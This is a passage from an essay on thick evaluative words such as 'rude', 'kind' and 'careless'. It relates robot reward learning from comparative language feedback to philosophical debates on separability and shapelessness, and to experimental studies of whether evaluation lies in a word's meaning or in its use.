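The list of phrases for slowing down includes "Move more sluggish" and "Move more moderate" alongside "Move slower". "Sluggish" is normally a criticism of slowness, while "moderate", if it evaluates at all, leans towards approval. The training data pairs both phrases with the same change, so the alignment loss pulls their vectors together. This is correct for the first stage, because both phrases describe a slower arm. T5 may preserve some trace of the difference, because it learned from ordinary text in which the two words are used differently, but nothing in this training requires it to. The second stage then gives both phrases the same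 positive valence, because it treats whatever the user says as a request, so a user who complained "more sluggish than before" would probably get an even slower robot.

The cube task also includes "Lift the cube better" and "Lift the cube worse". "Better" is a thin word, but it too could become a feature shift because the researchers had already decided what a good lift is. They scored success by whether the cube rose above a set height, or else by a weighted sum of the arm's distance from the cube and whether the arm was holding it. "Better" meant a higher score, so the researchers had made the evaluation in advance, when they chose the score, and the system learned their standard as if it were one more physical property.

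### How well it worked

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues measured how often ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) was positive for trajectories and phrases the system had not seen in training. It was positive 84.9% of the time for the cube task and 82.9% for the button task, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they kept T5 fixed and trained only the trajectory network, accuracy fell to 76.3% and 73.4%. The test is lenient, because a vector passes if it points even slightly the right way. The full system still gets about one pair in six wrong, though most of the phrases are as plain as "move lower".

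For the second stage, they simulated users with known reward weights. The language-based learner approached the true preferences in fewer queries than a learner that asked users to choose between two trajectories. But each simulated user picked a phrase, with some randomness, based on the feature where the robot fell furthest short of that user's ideal. They had therefore more or less assumed that people ask for what they want.

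The study with real people is more informative, although it had only ten participants. On average they rated their experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, so they were not typical members of the public. A real robot arm had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on a stove. The researchers trained the system on 321 recorded movements and used another 32 for the study. Each participant answered 20 queries with each method, and five people started with each. For a language query they watched one movement and typed a comment, while for a comparison query they watched two and chose one. After every five queries they rated the movement that the system currently ranked highest.

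| | Language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Language scored 23.9% higher on average across survey questions on topics such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it. Participants also took 11.3% less time per query with language, including typing. Ratings of the robot's movements were also higher with language, and the difference was statistically significant over the whole session.

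These results support using comments rather than comparisons to teach a robot, at least for this task. They are weaker evidence about learning personal values, because the instructions told participants to get the spoon and avoid the pan, and left only the speed to their own taste. The instructions also suggested phrases to type, including "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". "Adept" is arguably thick, since it praises someone for a particular kind of skill. The robot could handle the word because, as with the cube, the researchers had already defined success at picking up the spoon.

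### Later systems

The method grew out of a workshop paper, *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which built most of its phrases by putting an adjective or its opposite after "Move". That version improved trajectories one comment at a time and did not yet learn a reward.

Hirota and colleagues keep the fixed phrase vectors and add a way of choosing which trajectory to show next. The system looks for a trajectory where the user's comment is hard for it to predict but the user is likely to be sure what to say. It predicts comments with a model that assumes a linear reward and makes a phrase more likely the better its vector matches φ* − φ, the difference between the user's ideal trajectory and the one shown. Comments depend on the trajectory shown even though the reward is linear, because users stop asking for speed once the arm is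 as fast as they like. In a further study with ten people, choosing queries this way raised survey scores by 8.31% over random queries, but ratings of the robot's movements did not differ significantly. Hirota and colleagues leave remarks such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work, and suggest that a language model might use the context to identify which features such remarks concern.

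Other recent systems already do something like this. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives a language model an instruction and a demonstration of the task. The language model works out what an ambiguous instruction means and which parts of the situation are relevant, and the learned reward is trained to ignore the rest. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* makes nearly the opposite assumption from Yang and colleagues. In its account, a correction depends on both the user's features and weights, but its model leaves out the weights to keep inference simple.

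A phrase vector captures what the user wants changed, but not why. The vector for "Move farther from the stove" would be the same whether the user was worried about fire or about knocking over a pan. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes work on richer feedback as a move from learning which trajectory people prefer to learning "why a behavior should be rewarded or corrected", but that description is too generous for phrase vectors.

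The most direct evidence on context comes from QuickLAP, the driving system in which users nudge the steering wheel while they speak. Abi Nader and colleagues tested it with six phrases meant to convey "avoid the traffic cone". The error in the learned weights ranged from 0.167 for "Steer clear of the cone" to 0.277 for "Be careful". Nudges without words gave an error of about 0.51, so even "Be careful" helped a good deal. "Be careful" did so well because the language model also received a list of how the nudge had changed each feature. Without that list, the model could not reliably connect vague phrases to the right features.

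The comparison puts "be careful" at a slight disadvantage, because the test counted only one interpretation as correct. A driver who says it near a cone may also want the car to slow down or leave more room for other traffic. QuickLAP can respond to such a wish only within limits, because it caps each weight change that the language model proposes at five times the change the nudge made to that feature. If the driver steers away from the cone and the car's speed stays the same, "be careful" cannot change the weight on speed.

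## Can the descriptive part of "rude" be stated without the evaluation?

A fixed direction suits "faster" because anyone can tell which of two robot arms is faster without caring about speed. To treat "rude" the same way, a designer would need a description of rude behaviour that someone could apply without caring about manners. The British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed something close to this in 1958, when she argued that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude.

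Suppose a company's email assistant answers a new supplier's long and friendly proposal with "No. Don't write again." The reply indicates a lack of respect, and the supplier takes offence. On Foot's view, anyone who accepts this description but denies that the reply was rude contradicts themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she was arguing against the "is-ought gap", the principle that no evaluation follows from purely descriptive premises. Calling a reply rude condemns it in much the same way as calling it bad, so if "rude" follows from a description, a condemnation does too.

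Critics answer Foot with examples of words that carry values they reject. Take the inference "This dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way." It has the same form as Foot's, but someone who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual displays can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradiction. Hare had already made the point with an ethnic slur. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, learning that someone comes from Germany does not commit anyone to the contempt expressed by "Kraut".

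This reply doesn't quite show that Foot was wrong about "rude". A person who hates the word "prune" may insist on calling the fruit a "dried plum", but it is still a prune. Likewise, the dance might be lewd even if a liberal viewer refuses to call it that. The viewer would then have to deny that calling something "lewd" always condemns it. Whether that denial is right depends on whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or only of its use.

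For a designer, the description itself is the bigger problem. Even if everything that fits it is rude, some rude behaviour may not fit it. A guest who talks through a friend's recital is rude even if the friend is too used to it to take offence. The description may not be neutral either. If "lack of respect" means less respect than the other person is due, somebody has to judge what is due. If it just means a failure to show esteem, the description covers too much. An accountant who testifies that her boss took bribes may offend him by showing that she has no esteem for him, but she isn't being rude.

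### The outsider

The best-known argument against neutral descriptions of this kind comes from John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). McDowell was arguing against philosophers, Hare among them, who thought that a value judgement combines two things: noticing some neutral feature of the world, and having an attitude to it. He called pulling these apart "disentangling". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out his argument roughly as follows:

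1. If a value word can be disentangled into an evaluation and a neutral description with the same extension, then someone could master the word's extension without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could master the extension in that way.
3. So the word cannot be disentangled into those two things.

The first premise is that if a neutral description alone settles which cases a word covers, then someone can learn to identify those cases just by learning the description. For example, someone could learn which people a bigot calls "Krauts" by learning to recognise Germans, without knowing why the bigot dislikes them.

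In the second premise, to "master" a word is to be able to apply it correctly to new cases and recognise one's own mistakes. Memorising every remark that people have called rude so far would not be enough. McDowell claims that an outsider to the community's values couldn't master the word in this way. He accepts that someone could predict how a community uses a word of praise without sharing its admiration, but denies that they could do so "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Elstein and Hurka 2009, *From thick to thin*). A new employee who finds the office etiquette absurd, but can see what it is for, is not an outsider in McDowell's sense.

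Support for the second premise comes mostly from examples. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) imagines an adult deciding whether to share chocolate with a small child who desperately wants some. Refusing might be cruel. If the adult is worried about the child's teeth, refusing might be kind. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing might be kinder, even if it's bad for her teeth. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and the list of relevant facts has no obvious end. Kirchin calls this "outrunning", because "kind" seems to outrun any description of the cases so far.

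"Tactful" is similar. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) points out that leaving a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting is often impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. An outsider who knew only that a community disapproves of interruptions would get that case wrong.

Hare accepted the first premise and rejected the second. He thought an outsider could observe what the old cases had in common and look for it in new ones. McDowell's supporters answer that this common feature is itself evaluative, so the outsider would not see it.

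### Descriptive equivalence and shapelessness

Descriptive equivalence is the claim that, for every thick term such as "rude", someone has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description that applies to exactly the same cases. The description has to be intelligible on its own. "Rude, but without the criticism" would not qualify, because only someone who already understood "rude" could apply it.

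Shapelessness is the claim that the things an evaluative word covers share no unifying likeness that anyone could state without evaluation. If "rude" is shapeless, it has no neutral definition. Researchers also couldn't discover, as chemists did with water and H2O, a measurable property that all rude acts and no other acts have, even one that is no part of what "rude" means. On Roberts's account, the neutral likeness itself doesn't exist, so the problem isn't just that English lacks a word for it.

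McDowell's side accepts that rudeness depends on the facts. The email to the supplier was rude because of its wording, its timing and the relationship between the two companies. Most philosophers accept some form of supervenience, which here means that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. In a passage that Roberts quotes, McDowell argues that this lets us tell apart any two cases that differ in value, but that however many rude cases we list in neutral terms, "there may be no way" in those terms of grouping just those cases together.

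Roberts adds that, if thick words are shapeless, two actions could match in all their own neutral properties while only one was tactful, because their circumstances differed. An email that says "Let me know by Friday" might be fine to send to a colleague and rude to send to a client whose husband died yesterday, and no measurement of the text could distinguish the two cases.

Separability is the claim that a thick word's descriptive and evaluative aspects are distinct components. McDowell's argument counts against this claim only if separability requires a neutral description that covers the same cases as the word, and Roberts shows that it doesn't. On the simplest separabilist account, an act is tactful if it has some neutral property T and is good because it has T. Hare also held that anyone who calls one thing good for having T must say the same of everything else that has it. On his version,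 T by itself picks out all the tactful acts, so McDowell's argument applies. Other accounts let the description narrow down the cases without settling which acts are tactful, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

The argument misses them for a reason. Roberts notes that McDowell was writing about value words in general, including thin ones like "good", which have hardly any descriptive content to separate out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument would count equally against someone who thought that the meaning of "chaste" was indivisible but that some neutral description happened to match it.

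### What inseparability adds

If the outsider argument doesn't establish inseparability, those who believe in inseparability need another argument. Even shapelessness is not enough, since Roberts constructs a separabilist account that accepts it. On that account, a tactful act belongs to some broad neutral type and has properties that make it good. Those properties don't resemble each other from one tactful act to the next in any way that can be described neutrally, but the description and the evaluation are still distinct.

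Roberts argues that to rule this out, inseparabilists have to say that the evaluation in "tactful" is not a thin one. On this view, calling someone tactful is itself an evaluation and need not involve calling them good in any respect. We have to evaluate each case to settle which features make an act tactful, and no principle could specify them in advance. We might be able to describe the area roughly, such as "something to do with other people's feelings", but even that is not guaranteed.

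This fits some uses of "rude" quite well. Closing the door on a persistent fraudster is arguably rude, but no worse for being rude. Most people, though, would explain what makes a word evaluative by its connection with good and bad, and Roberts admits that inseparabilists owe another explanation. One suggestion is that a word is evaluative because people can always contest it in a way that no stipulation could settle.

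Kirchin also rejects separability, but he is unusually critical of the shapelessness argument. If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, an outsider could in principle list them all. The argument therefore works only if the variations on the chocolate case are endless. Kirchin finds no reason to believe they are, except a prior conviction that kindness can't be described neutrally. He thinks the weaker claim that they are *probably* endless begs the question just as badly.

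Kirchin offers a more modest argument in its place. Even an outsider who had the right list could never be sure it was complete, yet ordinary speakers are fairly confident when they apply "kind" to new cases. Their confidence would be strange if they were following a neutral pattern, but it makes sense if the pattern is simply kindness. Kirchin doesn't consider this argument decisive, and it seems weaker than he allows. Native English speakers confidently reject "a red big bus", although few could state the rule for adjective order. Since people can confidently follow a pattern they couldn't describe, their confidence with "kind" is little evidence that the pattern is evaluative.

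### Keeping the parts distinct

Separabilists can accept in several ways that an outsider would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1992 proposal by Stephan Burton, who analyses a thick term as meaning that something is good or bad "in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. "Selfish" would roughly mean bad in a certain way, in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others. Not every instance of putting oneself before others would count as selfish. Taking a benefit for yourself when two other people could have had it might not be selfish, but taking it when seven could have had it might be. Such details help to decide whether the word applies, but they are not part of its meaning.

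It is unclear how anyone would know which details matter. If they must already understand "selfish", the analysis relies on the word it is supposed to explain. Roberts points out that this kind of account also requires that there be no manageable set of rules for when putting oneself first is bad. If there were, someone could add the rules to the description so that it covered exactly the selfish acts, and McDowell's argument would apply again. So if the account is right, a designer who hopes to write such rules will not be able to.

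Elstein and Hurka give two patterns of analysis, and in both, an evaluation can affect which cases the word covers. Their example of the first pattern is "distributively just". To call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not specify these properties. The description excludes anything that is not a distribution, so someone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" has misused the term. But the description does not determine which distributions are just. An egalitarian thinks equality makes a distribution good, while someone else thinks rewarding merit does. On this analysis, they can disagree about justice while meaning the same thing by the word.

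Jonathan Dancy, an inseparabilist, objected to an earlier proposal of this sort, arguing that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that it could stand alone, but say it would be only the concept of a distribution, and many distributions are unjust. Their answer seems right, because a description can partly fix a word's extension without fixing it completely.

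The unspecified properties raise a more troublesome objection. Elstein and Hurka assume that these properties make *anything* that has them good, which implies that there is a neutral pattern in the world even though the meaning doesn't state it. Roberts observes that an outsider could then find the pattern, though this would be very unlikely. Anyone who believes in shapelessness will reject Elstein and Hurka's assumption, and Roberts's own separabilist account, which accepts shapelessness, does without it. Kirchin complains that using the letters X, Y and Z for these properties makes the analysis look much shorter than a real one would be.

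The second pattern is meant for virtues and vices, and puts a further evaluation inside the description. Elstein and Hurka analyse a courageous act as a good act that involves accepting harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it, where any act that does this is good for that reason. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who dies rather than give a robber a nickel is foolhardy. "Goods" evaluates the goal, not the act, so people who disagree about goals will disagree about who is courageous. If an employee ruins her career with a purely symbolic protest, people who value symbolic acts in themselves may call her courageous, and others will call her foolhardy.

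The same device deals with a well-known problem about cruelty. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, while leading a gifted young person astray to keep them from developing their talent may be very cruel and cause no obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty involves causing some *evil*, out of desire for it or indifference to it. Wasted talent can be an evil, and the surgeons neither desired the pain nor were indifferent to it.

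Elstein and Hurka do not discuss "careless", but their second pattern fits it well. A careless act might be one that is bad because it is done with fewer precautions than the badness of the possible harm calls for. The embedded evaluation is how bad the harm would be, which the session log in the deletion example left out.

An inseparabilist could object that the pattern gets the order backwards, because we have to rely on earlier judgements about courage to tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage. Elstein and Hurka grant that judgements about virtues are sometimes evidence about which goals are good, but deny that they explain why those goals are good. The Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth saving, and Greece would have been worth saving even if nobody had attacked it. Kirchin doubts that one or two embedded evaluations are enough, because he thinks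 people have to grasp the evaluative point of the whole concept to see which descriptions are relevant. He also thinks the first pattern works badly for words whose valence varies. Elegance is usually a merit in a poem, but it can be a fault in one that is supposed to feel raw. An analysis of "elegant" that allowed for good, bad and neutral cases would be too loose to be much use as a guide to using the word.

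Brent Kyle suggests that thick concepts are thin concepts with something filled in, just as context fills in "Chuck is ready" to mean that he is ready for work or ready to party. On this expansion view, "kind" is roughly *good [to someone as an end]* and "courageous" is roughly *true [to a good cause despite risk]*. This is a form of separability because the thin concept is a distinct component, but the rest need not be a neutral description that covers the same cases. Kyle writes in the PhilArchive abstract that the view has "many features that Inseparabilists want".

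The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kyle's formula would count many reckless acts as courageous. For example, a driver who runs red lights to get food to a charity kitchen before it closes is being true to a good cause despite risk. Kyle offers the formulas only as rough illustrations, and requiring that the cause be worth the risk could repair this one, but that requirement would add another evaluation, in much the same place as Elstein and Hurka's.

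### Two parts, but no fixed direction

The reward learners described earlier first identify which features a remark concerns, then estimate how good or bad the speaker thinks those features are. This order fits Hare's account of thick words, in which the description determines which cases a word applies to and the evaluation comes afterwards. It doesn't fit the later separabilist accounts.

| Account | Are description and evaluation distinct? | Does a neutral description in the meaning settle which cases the word covers? |
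|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes | Yes |
| Burton | Yes | No |
| Elstein and Hurka | Yes | No |
| Kyle | Yes | It need not |
| Roberts's inseparabilist | No | No |

Let φ(x) be the measurable features of an email x, including facts about who is writing to whom. On Hare's account, whether x is rude depends only on φ(x). On Elstein and Hurka's, it depends on both φ(x) and v, a set of standards about what people owe one another. If v changes, an email can become rude or stop being rude even though φ(x) stays the same.

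Two offices could agree on how many words an email contains but disagree about whether it is rude. In one, people think that busy colleagues deserve short answers, so "No." is a considerate reply. In the other, people think that everyone is owed a greeting and a reason, so "No." is rude. An email would need to be longer to be "less rude" in the second office, but not in the first. A designer who knows that "rude" has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts still doesn't know whether "less rude" means longer or shorter emails.

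Simon Blackburn, another separabilist, uses almost the same vocabulary as the engineers. In a passage that Kirchin quotes, he writes of "two vectors or dimensions" that interact. To call someone pig-headed is to say that they are firm in their opinions, and *unduly* so. Firmness is descriptive, but nobody can tell how much of it makes a person pig-headed without a view about how firm people ought to be.

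A learner could still find a direction that works locally. If the second office's standards stay the same, then on Elstein and Hurka's assumptions some neutral features distinguish what its staff call rude, and enough examples might reveal them. The learner doesn't need to share those standards, only to predict what the staff will object to. The direction would fail if the assistant moved to the first office or the staff changed their minds about greetings. If "rude" is shapeless, there may be no direction that works reliably even within one office.

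### Would a trained network refute shapelessness?

McDowell's outsider was a human being. Replacing the outsider with a neural network is an extrapolation from the debate, not a claim made by the philosophers above. The comparison is tempting because a network looks like an outsider that somebody could build.

Suppose engineers train a network on 100,000 emails that office workers have marked as rude or not rude, and on new emails it agrees with the workers as often as they agree with one another. Its inputs are numbers that stand for pieces of text, and its arithmetic has no term for what people owe each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shapelessness is false to the extent that someone can learn which things an evaluative word applies to from the non-evaluative similarities among those things. The network appears to have learned this for "rude".

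Getting all of its labels from insiders can't alone disqualify it, because the human outsider gets labels too. In Kirchin's version, she follows a friendly insider around, writes down the neutral features of everything the insider calls kind, and then has to carry on alone. The important condition is that she may not do this by imagining what it's like to be an insider or by drawing on evaluative concepts of her own. If she succeeded in either of those ways, she would probably be turning into an insider, and her success would not be evidence about neutral descriptions.

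A network built on a language model almost certainly breaks this rule. Before training on any labelled emails, it has already learned from a vast amount of text in which people complain about rudeness, apologise for it, excuse it and argue about whether a remark was really rude. It may have learned to group emails by evaluative similarities, such as "treats the reader's time as worthless". A defender of shapelessness would expect a machine with that training to do well. This objection depends only on whether the similarities the model uses come from insiders' evaluations, not on whether it understands manners or cares about them.

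McDowell denied that the rude cases have a likeness that someone could state in neutral terms. The network computes its verdict from neutral inputs, but that doesn't show that such a likeness exists. Human insiders also reach their verdicts from light and sound, through physical processes in the brain, and McDowell never denied that. Roberts compares "rude" with "animal". Animals may have nothing in common at the level of basic physics, although they plainly have something in common at the level of biology. A network's millions of numerical settings might likewise amount to an enormously long list of alternatives, "this combination, or that one, or that one", united only by all being rude. Roberts's inseparabilist denies that a list like that picks out a single property.

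If defenders of shapelessness treat every failure by a network as support for their claim, and attribute every success either to absorbed evaluations or to a shapeless list, then no result could count against the claim. They ought to say in advance what result would count against it.

A fairer test would use a network with no earlier training on human text. Its inputs would be a fixed list of neutral measurements, such as who interrupted whom, how loudly they spoke, how long they had known each other and which of them was senior. Engineers would train it on labelled cases from one setting, perhaps business meetings, and test it on very different ones, such as funerals and bus queues. If it classified the new cases as insiders do, and especially if somebody could state the rule it had learned in a page or so, it would be hard to maintain that "rude" is shapeless. Failure would be less informative,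 since the list might have left out a measurement that mattered. The test would still be imperfect, because people who know what rudeness is would have chosen the measurements, and their choice might give the network part of the answer.

An engineer who only wants fewer rude emails can use the language model whether or not "rude" is shapeless. But the model's rudeness score would not be the neutral description the designer was looking for, because it includes other people's judgements about manners. A reward function that uses the score as a feature, alongside word count and time of sending, includes those judgements among features that were supposed to be purely factual.

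## Is the evaluation part of the word's meaning or of its use?

When a manager tells the email assistant "That reply was rude", she both describes the reply and criticises it. Philosophers disagree about where the criticism comes from. Being bad may be part of what "rude" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, or listeners may infer the criticism because people seldom call something rude unless they disapprove of it. A system that reads feedback could look up the evaluation if it is part of the word's meaning, but if it comes from how people use the word, the system has to consider who is speaking and about what.

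Settling this would not settle separability, since a separabilist can put the evaluation in either place.

### Five answers

The most common answer is the semantic view, which holds that the evaluation is part of what the speaker literally says. Just as "Tom is a bachelor" can't be true if Tom is married, "The reply was rude" can't be true unless the reply was bad in some way.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes for granted that they joined. Cepollaro (2017), in *The semantics and pragmatics of slurs and thick terms*, treats the evaluation as a presupposition. On such an account, someone who says "The reply was rude" asserts that the reply was of a certain kind and takes for granted that replies of that kind are bad.

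A conventional implicature is a suggestion that comes with a word but doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile". The word "but" also suggests that agility is surprising in someone so tall. If "rude" conveys its evaluation this way, the manager could call a perfectly good reply rude and be saying something true, though misleading.

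Conversational implicature requires more inference from the listener. Someone who answers "Are you coming to the party?" with "I have to work" conveys that she isn't coming, although her words don't mean that. The listener infers it by assuming that her answer is relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn occasionally suggests that thick terms convey evaluation this way.

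Pekka Väyrynen proposed the fifth answer in his book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). On his view, a manager who says "The reply was rude" is mainly classifying the reply as rude. The badness of rudeness is normally "not at issue", meaning that it stays in the background. Listeners pick it up by default because everybody knows that people who use the word mostly disapprove. It becomes the main point only if somebody challenges it.

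### Denials, questions and conditionals

One way to choose between these views is to put the word in sentences that don't assert that anything was rude, such as "It wasn't rude", "Was it rude?" and "If it was rude, redo it". None of them criticises this particular reply. But the speaker still seems to assume that rudeness is a fault. (The conditional is a poor test, because "If it was long, redo it" also treats length as a fault. The order to redo it supplies the criticism. "If it was rude, the supplier will notice" is better.)

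The assumption is hard to notice with "rude" because hardly anyone objects to it, so philosophers prefer examples whose values many people reject, such as "chaste". Similarly, someone who thinks women should not have to meet a special standard of manners won't call a colleague's email "unladylike". For the same reason, she will also avoid saying "It wasn't unladylike" or asking "Was it unladylike?"

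Linguists say that an evaluation which survives in this way "projects". Literal content doesn't normally project. For example, "Is Tom a bachelor?" doesn't convey that Tom is unmarried. Conversational implicatures mostly don't project either. "I have to work" can suggest that the speaker will miss the party, but "I don't have to work" doesn't. Presuppositions, conventional implicatures and Väyrynen's background implications do project.

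Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, defends the semantic view against this argument. He points out that "She's not happy" usually suggests that she is unhappy, without literally saying so. "Not chaste" could likewise suggest "unchaste", which an objector would also refuse to call anyone. Questions and conditionals need a different explanation. If chastity has to be good, people who see nothing good in it must think that nobody is chaste, so they won't ask a question that assumes someone might be. This defence is coherent, but it needs two explanations for what looks like one pattern.

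### Taking the criticism back

Another test is whether speakers can use the word and then withdraw the evaluation without contradicting themselves. "I ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying I left any" is a little evasive but consistent. "Tom is a bachelor, but I'm not saying he's unmarried" is a contradiction. Philosophers had relied on their own intuitions to decide whether "It was rude, but I don't mean bad" is more like the first sentence or the second.

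In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) recruited 868 English speakers online, trained them to recognise contradictions and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed. Each participant saw one type of sentence. In a typical one, Sally called Amy's behaviour rude and added "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it. Participants rated whether Sally contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The researchers used six negative and six positive thick words, applied either to behaviour or to character, and compared them with ordinary implicatures and literal meaning.

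| What Sally takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Implicature that depends on the situation | The chocolate is good value, so we should buy it | 2.70 |
| Implicature that usually comes with the wording | "Some of the cookies" means not all | 3.04 |
| Praise of behaviour | "Friendly" | 5.98 |
| Praise of character | "Friendly" | 6.22 |
| Criticism of character | "Rude" | 7.21 |
| Criticism of behaviour | "Rude" | 7.29 |
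| Part of the literal meaning | A couch is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |

Together, the thick words scored slightly but significantly below literal meaning and far above the implicatures. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from literal meaning. Participants found it more contradictory to call behaviour "rude" and then withdraw the criticism (7.65 on average) than to call something a lake and deny that it consists of water (6.10). "Honest" averaged only 5.12, and opinions varied widely.

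These ratings count against the view that the evaluation is a conversational implicature, but they don't prove the semantic view. Väyrynen argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a failed attempt to cancel an evaluation directly doesn't show that it belongs to what the speaker literally says. "Shaq is tall but agile, and his agility is no surprise in a tall man" also sounds close to a contradiction, yet the surprise suggested by "but" isn't part of what makes the sentence true. Presuppositions resist direct withdrawal too. Willemsen and Reuter grant this about presuppositions and conventional implicatures. They classify Väyrynen's view as a kind of conversational implicature view, so their experiment would count against it. He rejects this classification because speakers can't directly withdraw the evaluation.

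He thinks speakers can set the evaluation aside in less direct ways. Suppose a fraudster keeps writing to the company, the assistant answers "Get lost", and the manager hasn't decided whether she minds. She might say "Whether or not it's a bad thing, that was rude." This sounds much better than "Whether or not he's married, Tom is a bachelor." If she is using "rude" literally, the evaluation can't be part of what she literally says. It can't easily be a conventional implicature either, because "Whether or not it's surprising in a tall man, Shaq is tall but agile" sounds wrong.

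| View | Does the evaluation survive in a question? | Can a speaker take it straight back? | Can a speaker set it aside indirectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Not without a further explanation | No | No |
| Presupposition | Yes | No | Perhaps, if it comes from the conversation rather than the word |
| Conventional implicature | Yes | No | No |
| Conversational implicature | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
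| Not at issue | Yes | No | Yes |
| What speakers seem to do | Yes | No, especially with criticism | Apparently |

Väyrynen's view fits these patterns best, though he designed it with them in mind, and it covers several possible mechanisms. The last column has the weakest support because it rests on philosophers' judgements about slightly odd sentences, and the experiments tested only direct withdrawal. Defenders of the semantic view can reply that anyone who accepts such a sentence is not taking the word literally.

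In her commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Cepollaro similarly points out that both sides can explain the ratings. A semanticist can say that participants interpreted Sally non-literally so that she wouldn't be contradicting herself, which lowered the scores. According to a pragmatist, the scores could instead have been raised because the evaluation accompanies the word so regularly that people struggle to ignore it.

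### Praise is easier to withdraw than blame

None of the five views predicts the gap between positive and negative words. The gap had already appeared in a smaller experiment with 205 participants. Willemsen and Reuter (2020) followed that experiment with three others, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, to find out why. Another group rated the positive words as more strongly positive than the negative words were negative, so milder positive words do not explain the gap.

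A better candidate is that people think of exceptions more easily for virtues. Honesty can be tactless, but it's hard to imagine a case where someone was cruel to just the right degree. Willemsen and Reuter tried to rule this out with sentences like "What Tom did was courageous, but good", which they thought would discourage people from looking for exceptions. Participants still found the positive versions more natural. The sentences probably didn't work as intended, since "but" invites a contrast between courage and goodness, and the obvious way to make sense of it is to think of courage that wasn't good. In the 2021 experiment, participants also took longer over the positive words, as they might if they were thinking of exceptions.

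In 2020, Willemsen and Reuter favored a social explanation, that calling someone "rude" without meaning to criticize may damage the person's reputation, while calling someone "friendly" without meaning to praise does little harm. In line with this, participants agreed more strongly that Sally should have avoided the word if she meant no criticism (6.9 out of 9) than if she meant no praise (5.8).

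*The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found the same gap between thin words such as "good" and "bad", and few people would conclude that "good" isn't evaluative in meaning. So the gap doesn't show that praise is a matter of use and blame a matter of meaning. It does mean that "friendly" in feedback is weaker evidence of approval than "rude" is of disapproval. People often call a merely decent person friendly or honest, as Baumgartner (2022) observes in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, but they don't usually call someone cruel for behaving slightly worse than expected.

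### Criticism without a request

The assistant also needs to know whether "That was rude" means it should write differently next time. Willemsen and Martens, in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, tested this link between evaluation and action. In one experiment, 400 people read about Sally, who was considering an option and wrote down that it would be, for example, "cruel". They rated, from −4 to +4, how far this would count against the option or in its favour. Ratings averaged −2.43 for negative thick words and +2.39 for positive ones. The results were similar when a friend made the remark to Sally.

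Four supposedly descriptive words averaged +1.11, which is oddly high for words that should be neutral. One of them was "pragmatic", which people often use as praise, so the comparison may understate how much evaluative words differ from descriptive ones.

In a further experiment with 601 people, a speaker described something Robin had done with an evaluative word such as "cruel", then denied saying that Robin should have acted differently. Participants saw little contradiction in this, rating it 3.80 out of 9 on average, about the same as for ordinary implicatures (3.66) and far below literal meaning (8.01). Thick words scored lower than thin ones. Cruelty may still give a reason against an act, since Robin may have had a reason to act differently but a stronger reason not to, a possibility that Willemsen and Martens acknowledge.

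It therefore seems possible to criticize something without requesting a change. People find it hard to hear "rude" without any criticism, but easy to hear it without a demand that someone should have acted differently. The comparative-language system that Yang and colleagues built treats every remark as a request, so it would always take criticism as a request for change. But the manager might call the reply to the fraudster rude and still want the next one to be the same.

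### Finding evaluative words by counting

Automatic sentiment scores don't distinguish words that evaluate from words for things people happen to like or dislike. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) point out in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* that one sentiment dictionary, which scores words from −1 to +1, gives both "rude" and "moldy" −0.71 and both "careless" and "empty" −0.33. By that measure, a programmer who asks the coding assistant to clear a folder and then reports "The folder is empty" would seem just as displeased as one who writes "careless".

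Reuter and colleagues looked for a better signal in a large collection of American English. They guessed that people often use "truly" and "really" to stress an evaluation, as in "truly awful", and counted how often each of 45 adjectives followed them. For each adjective, they divided both rates by the average rates for all 45 and took the mean of the two results. Of every thousand uses of "rude", for instance, 0.17 follow "truly" and 7.57 follow "really". The averages are about 0.84 and 5.6, so the calculation is

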